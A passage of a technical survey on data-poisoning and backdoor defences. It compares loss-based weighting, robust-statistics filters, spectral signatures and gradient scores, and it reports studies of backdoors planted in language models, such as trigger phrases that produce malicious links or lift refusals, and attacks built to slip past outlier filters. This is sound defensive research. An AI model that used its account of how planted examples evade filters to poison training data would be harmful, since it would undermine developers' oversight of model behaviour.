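### Where low loss misleads

Deleting the examples with the lowest losses does not work, according to Li, Koren and colleagues. The loss on planted images falls quickly on average, but some of these images keep a high loss. Two of the attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 planted images, so a filter that misses a few may not stop them. After about epoch 20, many clean images have low losses too. Without the threshold that keeps clean losses from falling too far, the list of suspects was unreliable.

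*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes the same overlap between poisoned and clean examples and concludes that no fixed loss threshold can separate them precisely. Instead, it selects the half of the data with the lowest losses, which contains a higher share of poisoned examples than the full dataset. Training the model to unlearn the other half then widens the gap in loss between the two groups, so the next split selects an even higher share of poisoned examples.

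Low loss does not always identify poisoned examples. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a systematic comparison of attacks and defences, tested anti-backdoor learning, which treats the images with the lowest loss as suspects, on CIFAR-10 against an attack that leaves every label correct. All 500 suspects were planted images when 10% of the training images were planted, but none were when 5% were planted. Picking 500 images at random would have found about 25 planted ones, so at 5% low loss did worse than chance. The method's second stage then unlearned 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place.

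Another attack stamps a small patch on the planted training images. In some runs, these images had no lower loss than clean ones, although the backdoor worked. Wu, Chen and colleagues suspect that random cropping during training sometimes cuts off the patch. If so, the network trains on an ordinary photograph with the wrong label, which has a high loss like any other mislabelled image. The same planted image can therefore have an unusually low loss in one epoch and an unusually high loss in the next.

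Weighting examples by loss depends on deciding in advance whether high or low losses are suspicious. Downweighting high-loss examples can catch mislabelled ones, but it gives more weight to backdoor examples that the model has learned. Downweighting low-loss examples has the opposite effect. At temperature 0.2, the planted example with loss 0.1 gets 43% of the weight. Reversing the weighting with a tilt of 5 cuts this to 6%, but the same tilt gives the mislabelled example in the original set almost all of the weight.

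Treating both very low and very high losses as suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. If five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the planted one has the lowest, it is exactly as far from the median as the worst-fitted clean example. A developer would have to know which kind of bad data to expect, and a dataset can contain both kinds.

### Before, during and after learning

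The weight of a planted example depends on when the algorithm measures its loss. The table tracks one planted example through training, with weights relative to those of a clean example whose loss stays at 0.35. As with preference pairs, the planted example's pull on the model is its weight times 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the planted label.

| Planted example | Loss | Weight, temperature 1 | Weight, temperature 0.2 | Pull, ordinary training | Pull, temperature 1 |
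|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.000002 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Partly learned | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fully learned | 0.05 | 1.35 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Entropic weights work as intended when the model has not yet learned the poisoned example. They still help when the example is partly learned, but its pull on the model is then five times as strong as when it was unlearned. Once the model has fully learned the example, it gets more weight than a clean one. Its pull is then weak because the model has little left to learn from it, but its weight still helps keep the backdoor in place. If later training starts to erase the backdoor, the example's gradient grows again. A developer who ranked examples by weight to find trustworthy ones would see this one at the top.

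One might therefore compute the weights early and then freeze them. This cannot work at the very start of DPO, but it is more promising for training on demonstrations, because a pretrained model already gives some responses a higher probability than others.

If the weights keep changing during training, a training step on one planted example can raise the weight of the others, because they share a trigger and the step lowers their loss. In a single pass through the data, the first planted examples get little weight because the model has not yet learned the trigger, and later ones get more as it learns. At temperature 1, about fourteen examples seen before the model has learned the trigger have the effect of one at full weight. The weights therefore delay the backdoor, and whether they prevent it depends on how many examples the attacker has planted.

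### Poison that passes for clean data

Backdoor images have low losses because the trigger is easy to learn. Other attackers make planted examples look normal. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied attacks that aim to raise a classifier's overall error. It tested five filters separately. One removed the examples with the highest training loss, and the others removed unusual inputs, such as those far from their neighbours or their class average.

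Each filter removed 5% of every class, so it could have removed all the planted examples, which amounted to only 3% of the clean data. Even so, the planted examples raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues conclude that planted examples need not have a high loss under the model trained on them. Stronger regularisation, which limits the effect of any one example, sometimes made the damage worse.

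Their attacker had big advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Filters did stop older attacks that took no account of them, but a developer cannot infer from this that a filter would stop an attacker who expects it.

In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues studied an attack that makes a network misclassify one particular image. The altered training images keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class. An outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 of the altered ones, where random removal would have caught 200. Removing 1,000 caught 467, compared with 400 at random, and left more than three quarters of the altered images in the training set.

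Even the number of planted examples a filter removes can be misleading. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched 500 planted images for the smallest subset responsible for the attack's success. When the network was trained from scratch, only 8%, about 40 images, mattered, so a filter could have removed the other 460 without stopping the attack. When only the last layer was trained, on top of a fixed pretrained network, about 90% mattered. The effective images were not the ones with the highest loss, and dropping high-loss images during training removed a larger number of clean ones.

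### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no score can work on every dataset, because a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained network was then biased towards "cat" whenever a photograph of something else contained a hat. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and the labels are correct, so it is unclear why a detector should flag these photographs.

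In their second example, which involves no attacker, a network trained on ordinary ImageNet data tends to label a photograph "tennis ball" when somebody adds a small tennis ball to it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise found that networks trained on clean data contain counterparts to most of the backdoors that attackers inject.

As with Huber contamination, the data alone may not show whether examples were poisoned. Suppose one dataset contains photos of cats in hats because their owners find the hats funny, and another contains such photos because an attacker added them. The two datasets can be identical, in which case any rule that computes weights from the data alone gives both the same weights, even though only one was poisoned.

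In chat data, too, a rare cue can have a consistent effect whether or not the examples are poisoned. The assistant might learn to include a link when a prompt contains "blue heron", just as it learns to reply in Welsh when a prompt is in Welsh. We object to the first because we know what the assistant is for, and the ten records don't contain that information.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence relies on an assumption and fails when that assumption is false, though they don't conclude that defence is hopeless. Some defences assume that planted and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation, and others assume that the trigger is small or has a simple shape. A third group assumes that planted examples do not help the model on clean data, which is false for some attacks with correct labels. A fourth assumes that every feature the model needs appears in more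 examples than the attacker can plant, but many useful features are rare. Anti-backdoor learning assumes that planted examples are easy to learn, while entropic weighting assumes that bad examples are hard to learn.

### Planted demonstrations

The assumption behind entropic weighting is reasonable when bad demonstrations contradict good ones. In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) taught simulated agents simple control tasks from demonstrations, some of which were adversarial. Their method measures the entropy of the agent's behaviour rather than of the weights. A demonstration that conflicts with the others raises this entropy by making the best action less certain, so the method gives that demonstration less weight.

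In a small grid world with two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, the method gave each correct demonstration a weight of 0.5 and the adversarial one a weight of zero. It also protected the agent in two standard control tasks until the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones. Random demonstrations were easier to detect, even when they were the majority, because they also contradict one another.

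A backdoor demonstration doesn't contradict the clean data, because the clean data contain no examples of what to do when the trigger appears. In the case of the router pair, other prompts about routers show how to reset one, but none shows what to do after the trigger "blue heron".

Attackers can also plant such demonstrations in instruction-tuning data for language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these data often come from crowd workers and open-source contributors and are difficult to vet. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) summarises a study by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 planted examples created a hidden trigger. Larger models seemed more susceptible in that study, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025).

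### Averages hide short passages

The evidence that planted examples have low losses comes mostly from image classifiers, where each image has one label. A demonstration can have hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them may be planted. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, ten of which form a planted link. If the ordinary tokens have an average loss of 1 and the link tokens have a loss of 6 each, the response has an average loss of 1.17. At temperature 1, this poisoned response gets 85% of the weight of a clean response with an average loss of 1, even though the model assigns the link tokens very low probability.

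Once the model has learned the link, the loss on those ten tokens is close to zero and the average loss falls to 0.97. The planted response then gets slightly more weight than the clean one.

Summing the token losses instead of averaging them gives the unlearned link much more influence on the example's weight. The link raises the total from 300 to 350, which at temperature 1 reduces the weight to almost nothing. But a clean response that is 50 tokens longer has the same total and gets the same weight. Using the highest average loss over any ten consecutive tokens would flag the link until the model learns it, but would also flag every unusual name, web address and line of code in the clean data.

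*BackFlush* (2026) reports that a language model that already contains a backdoor has a lower initial loss on new backdoor data than a clean model does. A developer who fine-tunes a model from an unknown source therefore cannot assume that poisoned examples will have unusually high loss, even before fine-tuning starts.

### A few hundred documents among millions

Planted examples can work even when their share of the training data is below any sensible contamination limit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much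 clean data as the smallest.

For the model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if a filter that deleted 1% of the data caught every planted document, it would delete more than 6,000 clean tokens for every planted one. An entropy floor based on the true contamination rate would keep the weights so close to equal that it would hardly restrict any document's influence.

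However, the loss on these documents should make them look like outliers before, during and after learning. Each contains several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A model can learn that gibberish follows the trigger, but it cannot predict which tokens will appear, so the loss on each one stays near log 200,000, or about 12. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor because its effect is easy to measure during training, but most useful backdoors would produce fluent text.

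Souly and colleagues used fluent text in their fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The model saw each example once, so any loss-based weight would have depended on how much the model had learned from earlier planted examples. Souly and colleagues did not test such weights.

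### Clean data can complete a backdoor

The effect of a planted example can also depend on the clean examples around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a language model write 5,000 lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. The prompts for these lists contained the name Michael, and the lists contained no words. A copy of the same model fine-tuned on the lists never answered ordinary questions in German.

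They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training didn't explain this, because training on the 5,000 planted lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Training on twenty times as many planted lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

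Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Suppose that a trait such as speaking German depends on a coefficient A for the task (writing number lists) and a coefficient B for the trigger (the name). Every planted example contains both, so the data determine only their sum, A + B = 1. Regularisation determines how that sum is split. If it penalises B nine times as heavily as A, the best split is A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, so the name alone has little effect. Adding clean lists, which have neither the name nor the trait, pushes A towards 0 and B towards 1.

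The effect extends beyond such hidden signals. With 600 planted examples of outdated bird names, at most 10% of the answers to Michael showed a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 72%. In an experiment with harmful traits, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 7% to 16%.

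This is a problem for any score computed on examples in isolation. An auditor who fine-tuned a model on the planted lists alone would see no German and might approve them. Scores based on removal would instead flag both the planted and the clean lists, because removing either the 5,000 planted lists or the 100,000 clean ones eliminates the backdoor.

Downweighting could even strengthen a backdoor. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were planted and disappeared when all of them were, so a weighting scheme that reduced the effective share of planted lists from nearly 100% to 30% might have this effect. However, few attackers control that much of a dataset.

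### Scores other than loss

Internal activations can separate planted from clean images much better than loss does. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, use loss only to choose two starting groups, taking the 1% of images with the lowest losses as probably planted and the 20% with the highest as probably clean. They then find the channels whose activations differ most between these groups, score every image by those channels, and divide the scores into two clusters. In each of eight rounds, they add newly identified clean images to the clean group.

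Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, this method caught an average of 99.95% of the planted images and flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. With 2,500 planted images among 50,000, that is about one missed image and 29 false alarms. However, the first step depends on the sign of the loss. If it selected 500 clean images as the planted group, as happened in BackdoorBench, the later steps would start from the wrong examples. If the dataset also contained ordinary labelling mistakes, many of the mislabelled images would start in the "clean" group because their losses are high.

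Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman look at gradients instead. In the attacks they studied, the gradients of the effective poisoned images moved away from those of their class early in training, each in its own direction. Their method groups the images of each class around central examples with similar gradients and drops any central example with no others near it. This removed the effective poisoned images while discarding fewer clean ones than filtering by loss.

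*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the opposite pattern in language models. It groups responses by the words they contain and finds that planted responses cluster together, while clean ones are more dispersed. This detected far more planted examples than earlier methods did on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. But polite refusals to harmful requests also resemble one another, and the number lists written under the German instruction may not form a distinct cluster.

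The problem of choosing a sign therefore extends beyond loss. One method treats isolated examples as suspicious and the other treats clustered ones as suspicious, and each choice suits the attacks used to test it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), on tracing a loss of safety back to the training data, cites GradSentry, a 2026 filter for language-model fine-tuning data. GradSentry uses the spectral entropy of gradients, which measures how evenly a gradient is spread across directions.

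Khaddaj and colleagues tie their score to the harm itself. They define the strength of a feature as the change in the model's output on examples with that feature when the training set contains one more of them:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and flag the examples that contain it. If some other feature is stronger, then it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and a defender has reason to worry about it anyway.

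The method worked against a range of standard attacks on images. To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less compute, but repeatedly training a large language model on different subsets would still take a lot. The strongest feature may also be harmless and useful, such as the language of the prompt in a set of instructions.

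## Can any weighting be guaranteed against outliers an adversary has chosen?

Each score for finding planted examples works against some attacks and fails against others. Robust statistics offers weights that work whatever the attacker does, as long as most of the data are clean and not too spread out. The guarantee covers only an average, but this is useful for training because gradient descent follows the average of the examples' gradients.

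### Ordinary points that move the mean

Suppose each example is a list of 10,000 numbers. In clean examples, the numbers vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. In the 10% of examples that an attacker plants, the numbers vary around 0.1 with a variance of 0.99.

A bias of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to see in any single number. Distance from the centre doesn't separate clean examples from planted ones either, since it is about 100 for both. Two planted examples are typically 140.7 apart, compared with 141.4 for two clean examples or one of each, but this difference is smaller than the variation of about 1 from pair to pair.

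The small biases still add up. They put the centre of the planted examples 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 away from zero, which moves the mean of the whole dataset by 1. Chance would move the mean of a million clean examples by only about 0.1.

The two groups are easy to separate if the defender knows the direction in which the attacker shifted the planted examples. Here, the sum of an example's 10,000 numbers, divided by 100, varies around 0 for clean examples and around 10 for planted ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. But the attacker could have raised some numbers and lowered others in any pattern, so the defender has to find the right direction among all possible ones.

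The attack shows up in the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of the data along every direction. The variance is about 1 along most directions but 10 along the attacker's, because the gap between the groups adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. With a million examples, chance alone would raise the largest variance only to about 1.2.

If a share ε of the examples have the same bias of length L, they move the mean by εL and add ε(1 − ε)L² to the variance. So if they add at most λ to the variance, they can move the mean by at most √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

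### What a small covariance guarantees

The key result of modern robust mean estimation extends this to planted examples of any kind. The weights start at 1/n and only ever decrease, so they may sum to less than one. Suppose that the good examples have a variance of at most σ² along every direction, and that two conditions hold:

1. The weights have lost no more mass on good examples than on bad ones.
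2. The weighted data have a variance of at most s² along every direction.

Then the distance between the weighted mean and the mean of the good examples is at most

√ε (σ + s) / (1 − 2ε)

Dong and colleagues prove a version with slightly different constants and describe it as implicit in earlier work.

For the proof, only the direction from the good mean to the weighted mean matters. Let y_i be the position of example i along it, with the good mean at 0 and the weighted mean at r, the error we want to limit. The good positions average zero, so rearranging the definition of the weighted mean gives

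W r = Σ_bad w_i (y_i − r) − Σ_good (1/n − w_i) y_i

where W is the weight left on the good examples. The first sum is the pull of the bad examples. They have a total weight of at most ε, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this sum is at most √ε · s. The second sum is the effect of the weight that good examples have lost. By the first condition that is also at most ε, so this sum is at most √ε · σ. Finally, W is at least 1 − 2ε, because the good examples start with 1 − ε and lose at most ε. Dividing by W gives the bound.

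A small group can thus move the mean only by being far out, which detectably increases the variance. With σ = 1 and s² = 1.2, the error is at most 0.83 at a contamination rate of 10% and 0.21 at 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If one only removed examples unusually far from the centre, an attacker could place the planted 10% together at the ordinary distance of 100 and move the mean by 10.

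The √ε is unavoidable if all we know about the clean data is their variance. Suppose 1% of the examples lie 10 units out in one direction and the rest lie at zero. The total variance is below 1, so the outlying examples could be clean, which would make the clean mean 0.1, or planted, which would make it 0. If we also know that the clean data have thin tails and know their covariance, the error of Dong and colleagues' method falls to order ε√log(1/ε), which at 1% contamination is about 0.02 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. The error falls because, when the covariance is known, it depends on how far the weighted covariance departs from the known one, not on the full size of the weighted covariance, as a lemma in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (2025) shows.

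### The soft filter

A developer can check the second condition but not the first, because nobody has marked the good examples. The soft filter satisfies the first condition through the way it removes weight:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance. If no direction has a variance above a set threshold, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the direction with the largest variance and give each example a score τ_i, its squared distance from the weighted mean along that direction.
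3. Multiply each weight by 1 − τ_i/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest score, and return to step 1.

The weighted sum of the scores is the variance along the chosen direction. If this variance is far above σ², the good examples cannot account for most of it, so most of it must come from the bad ones. Step 3 reduces each example's weight by w_i τ_i/τ_max, so it removes more total weight from the bad examples than from the good ones.

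In the example with 10,000 numbers, the average score is about 82 for planted examples and 2 for clean ones. The planted examples are a tenth of the data but contribute 8.2 of the overall average score of 10. If the largest score is 180, one pass removes 46% of the planted weight and 1% of the clean weight, and the error of the mean drops from 1.0 to about 0.58. Further passes reduce it more.

The weight removed from good and bad examples need not balance exactly. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) uses a soft filter that may remove up to five times as much weight from good examples as from bad ones. A filter can also draw a random threshold between zero and τ_max and delete every example that scores above it. An example's chance of deletion is then τ_i/τ_max, so its soft weight is proportional to its chance of surviving. Dong and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee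 for a random filter of this kind as for the soft one.

### Entropy over directions

An attacker can slow the filter by spreading the planted examples over many perpendicular directions. The filter handles these one at a time, so it may need as many rounds as there are dimensions. Quantum entropy scoring, or QUE, uses all of these directions at once to score how suspect each example is.

Instead of a single direction, QUE chooses a matrix U whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions and whose eigenvalues are non-negative weights on them that sum to one. It solves

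maximise α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, ⟨U, Σ⟩ is the average variance over the directions, weighted by U, and S(U) is the entropy of those weights. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the entropy of a quantum state. The solution is U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ), which gives a direction with variance λ_j a weight proportional to exp(αλ_j). An example's score is the sum of its squared distances from the mean along each direction, weighted by U.

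At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean, divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows without limit, only the direction with the largest variance counts. Suppose five directions have variances of 3, 2.8, 1, 1 and 1, and planted examples have inflated the first two. The table gives the scores of three examples.

| Example | Position relative to the mean | α = 0 | α = 1 | Top direction only |
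|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.2 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Planted | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 3.2 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Clean but distant | (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0 |

Scoring by distance alone ranks the clean example as the most suspicious, and scoring by the top direction alone misses the second planted example. At α = 1, both planted examples score far above the clean one.

QUE's weighting of directions is mathematically very similar to entropic weighting of examples. Both combine a linear objective with an entropy term and have exponential solutions, and α acts as the inverse temperature. In entropic weighting, the entropy term keeps the weight from concentrating on the best-fitted examples, whereas in QUE it keeps the outlier scores from depending on a single direction. The two methods also respond differently to groups of planted examples. Twenty router pairs that all fit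 well have low losses, so entropic weighting gives them high weights. If their features share an unusual direction, each additional pair raises the variance along that direction and so increases its weight in QUE.

The plain filter already has the guarantee, and entropy makes the filter faster. Dong and colleagues compute U from the sum of the covariances from several rounds, much as Majidi and colleagues' example weights accumulate past losses. The number of rounds then grows with the square of log d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions, this means about 85 rounds, ignoring constants, compared with up to 10,000 for the plain filter. The total running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

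### How well QUE finds outliers

Dong and colleagues also used the scores to rank examples by suspicion. They measured the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random clean example, where guessing gives 0.5. One dataset was synthetic, with 128 dimensions and outliers in several directions. Another used words from a Sherlock Holmes novel as clean data and words from Wikipedia articles as outliers. The third contained small photographs, some with a "dead" pixel set to a fixed value.

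For a wide range of α, QUE did better on all three than the distance from the mean or the top direction alone. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top direction grew with the number of outlier directions. Setting α = 4 after dividing the covariance by its largest eigenvalue worked well throughout.

However, on the two real datasets QUE had help from clean data. Dong and colleagues first rescaled the examples so that the clean ones had roughly equal variance in every direction, using a separate clean sample of similar words or images. Without this step, ordinary variation in the data can look like the work of outliers. On InternetAds, a public benchmark with 10% outliers, they did no rescaling, and QUE did worse than most of the alternatives:

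| Score | Chance of ranking an outlier above a clean example |
|---|---|
| Top direction only | 0.539 |
| QUE | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| Distance from the mean | 0.723 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.855 |

The outliers in InternetAds are far from their neighbours, so they can be identified individually. In the synthetic data, however, every clean example was farther from its neighbours than any outlier was. A high nearest-neighbour score can therefore indicate an outlier in one dataset and a clean example in another, and loss has the same problem.

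### From means to training

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients. It starts with an ordinary fit and computes each example's gradient at the fitted model. It then finds the direction along which the gradients vary most, removes examples that are far out along it, and refits, repeating these steps until the filter removes nothing more. On Osama and colleagues' regression test, Sever did about as well as robust risk minimisation.

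This works because the average gradient at the fitted model is zero. Let g be the average gradient of the good examples, which would also be near zero if the model fitted them well. The bad examples must cancel g, so their average gradient is −g(1 − ε)/ε. At 10% contamination, that is nine times as long as g. The variance of the gradients along g is then at least |g|²(1 − ε)/ε. If no direction has a variance above s², the length of g is therefore at most s√(ε/(1 − ε)).

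The line fitted to nine good observations and one bad one shows the advantage of Sever's gradient-based score over loss. The first fit had a lower loss on the bad observation than on the good ones, so both entropic weighting and hard trimming favoured it. Leaving out a factor of 2, the gradients are −1.83 for each good observation and 16.5 for the bad one. The bad observation's Sever score is therefore 81 times as high as that of a good one, and removing it gives the right slope.

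Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that Sever finds a model at which the gradient of the true risk has a length of order σ√ε, plus the fitting procedure's own error. The result requires the good gradients to have a variance of at most σ² along every direction, at every model within the allowed range. If the risk is convex, the model's risk is also close to the lowest possible. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees only an approximate critical point, which could be a poor model.

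Sever was tested on a spam filter with 5,116 input features, using an attack that Koh and colleagues designed to get past outlier filters. Planted messages amounting to 1% of the clean data never raised Sever's error above 7.3%, compared with 3% on clean data. The other methods, which included removing high-loss examples, had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% outliers, the mean squared error was 1.42 for Sever and 1.51 to 2.33 for the others, compared with 1.23 on clean data.

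At 3% contamination, a few attacks raised Sever's error on spam to as much as 13.5%. The model classified some planted messages correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them. Once the filter had removed the other planted messages, the model began to misclassify these, and the filter could then detect them. A third round of filtering brought the worst error down to 7.4%. The experiments used a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the data in a fixed number of rounds, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

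### Backdoors in learned representations

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports that methods of this kind could not reliably find backdoor examples. By the balancing argument, this may be because a backdoored model is still accurate on clean data, so the average gradient of the good examples stays near zero and the gradients of the planted examples have nothing to cancel out.

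Tran and colleagues therefore apply the score to the network's internal representation of each image, the list of numbers that one of its late layers computes. For each class, they find the direction along which these representations vary most. They remove the images farthest out along it, 1.5 times as many as they think an attacker may have planted, and retrain from scratch. Because the procedure covers every class, it also deletes clean images from classes that nobody attacked.

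In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the planted images amounted to 5% or 10% of one class. The filter removed every planted image in 9 of the 16 main experiments, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger rarely produced the attacker's class, at a rate within about one percentage point of that in a network trained on clean data. The same score failed on raw pixels because the network first has to amplify the trigger, which it does when it learns to rely on the trigger.

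Finding the planted images is harder than protecting a mean. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates planted from clean images almost completely if the two groups' means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the planted share. The required gap is 7.7σ when 10% of the images are planted and 24σ when 1% are. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier defences work only when the signature is large enough, and they use a robust covariance estimate to amplify it. SPECTRE rescales the representations with this estimate and then ranks them by their QUE scores, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes.

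### Spectral filters for language models

These methods are still in use. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists spectral signatures and Sever among current defences against poisoning. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) extends the filter to estimating means in which only a few coordinates matter.

Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that write code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested succeeded completely, even with only 1% of the data poisoned, and adapts spectral signatures to detect these attacks. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), like QUE, scores examples along several leading directions instead of only the first.

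*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient of one example with respect to the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and the example's score is an entropy that measures how evenly the total is spread across the matrix's 16 largest singular values. A high entropy marks the example as poisoned. The score needs no comparison with the rest of the dataset, whereas a QUE score depends on the covariance of all the examples.

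The GradSentry experiments covered four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. In all 16 combinations, the method found every planted example and reduced the attack's success to zero. Recall stayed at 100% as the poisoned share varied from 1% to 90%. False alarms were rare on three datasets, but on the fourth, WebQA, the reported scores imply that more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean.

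Every attack added the same phrase to the answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link, which may have made the task easier. The gradient for the output layer is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so it has no more non-zero singular values than there are tokens in the loss. If the loss covers only the answer, a four-token answer can score at most 0.5 on GradSentry's scale from 0 to 1, below its default threshold of 0.7. Adding a dozen tokens removes that limit. GradSentry's score may therefore partly reflect answer length, and a dataset with long clean answers would be a harder test.

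Other planted behaviours are harder to filter out. According to *Phantom Transfer* (2026), word-frequency filters, language-model judges and paraphrasing all failed to stop an attack on Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee in the theorem about weighted means applies to an average, not to individual examples. The theorem's first condition allows half of the removed weight to come from good examples, so a developer who accused every contributor whose examples lost weight could be wrong about half of them even when the guarantee holds.

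The guarantee also requires clean data with a limited spread. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) states the usual condition, stability, which requires that removing any small share of the clean examples changes neither their mean nor their covariance much. Real data often violate this. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that gradients commonly have a few directions with very large variance. Suppose 1% of the clean prompts are in Welsh, and their gradients differ from the rest by 20 standard deviations in a shared direction. The Welsh prompts raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 5, and the filter downweights them just as it would a planted group.

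A majority of the examples must be clean, and the bound becomes useless as ε approaches one half. But even if most of the dataset is clean, most examples of a particular kind of prompt may not be. For example, the prompts that contain "blue heron" may all come from the attacker.

Rare triggers are the most serious gap. The table shows how far out, in units of the clean standard deviation σ, planted examples can lie in a shared direction while adding at most σ² to the variance. A filter with a threshold of about twice the clean variance therefore leaves them all at full weight.

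| Planted share | Largest unnoticed bias | Resulting shift of the mean | Gap that ensures separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.33 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.03 | 77 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 | 245 |

The fewer examples an attacker plants, the more extreme each one can be without triggering the filter. The guarantee still holds because the mean hardly moves, but, like the bound for Trim-K, it doesn't limit the effect on a single kind of prompt.

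### Voting across separately trained models

Another family of defences guarantees individual predictions. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Changing one training example affects only one part, and so only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, no change to k examples can alter the result. For example, a prediction that wins by 15 votes to 5 is safe against four changed examples.

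This guarantee makes no assumption about how spread out the clean data are, and the training data may already contain planted examples. If there are at most k of them, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them. But the guarantee depends on the number of planted examples rather than their share, and k is always less than half the number of models.

Generated text complicates the vote because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish between guaranteeing that no token changes and guaranteeing that a particular harmful token or phrase does not appear. The second is often easier. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for one harmless token and 8 for another. An attacker might reverse this by changing two training examples, but would have to change the votes of at least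 seven models to make a harmful token with no votes win.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that chooses which of 150 software tools to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, so each copy learned from only 100. For the median test case, changing up to 249 examples was guaranteed not to switch the ensemble's choice to another tool. That is 0.5% of the data and the most that 500 models allow. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though they could run in parallel.

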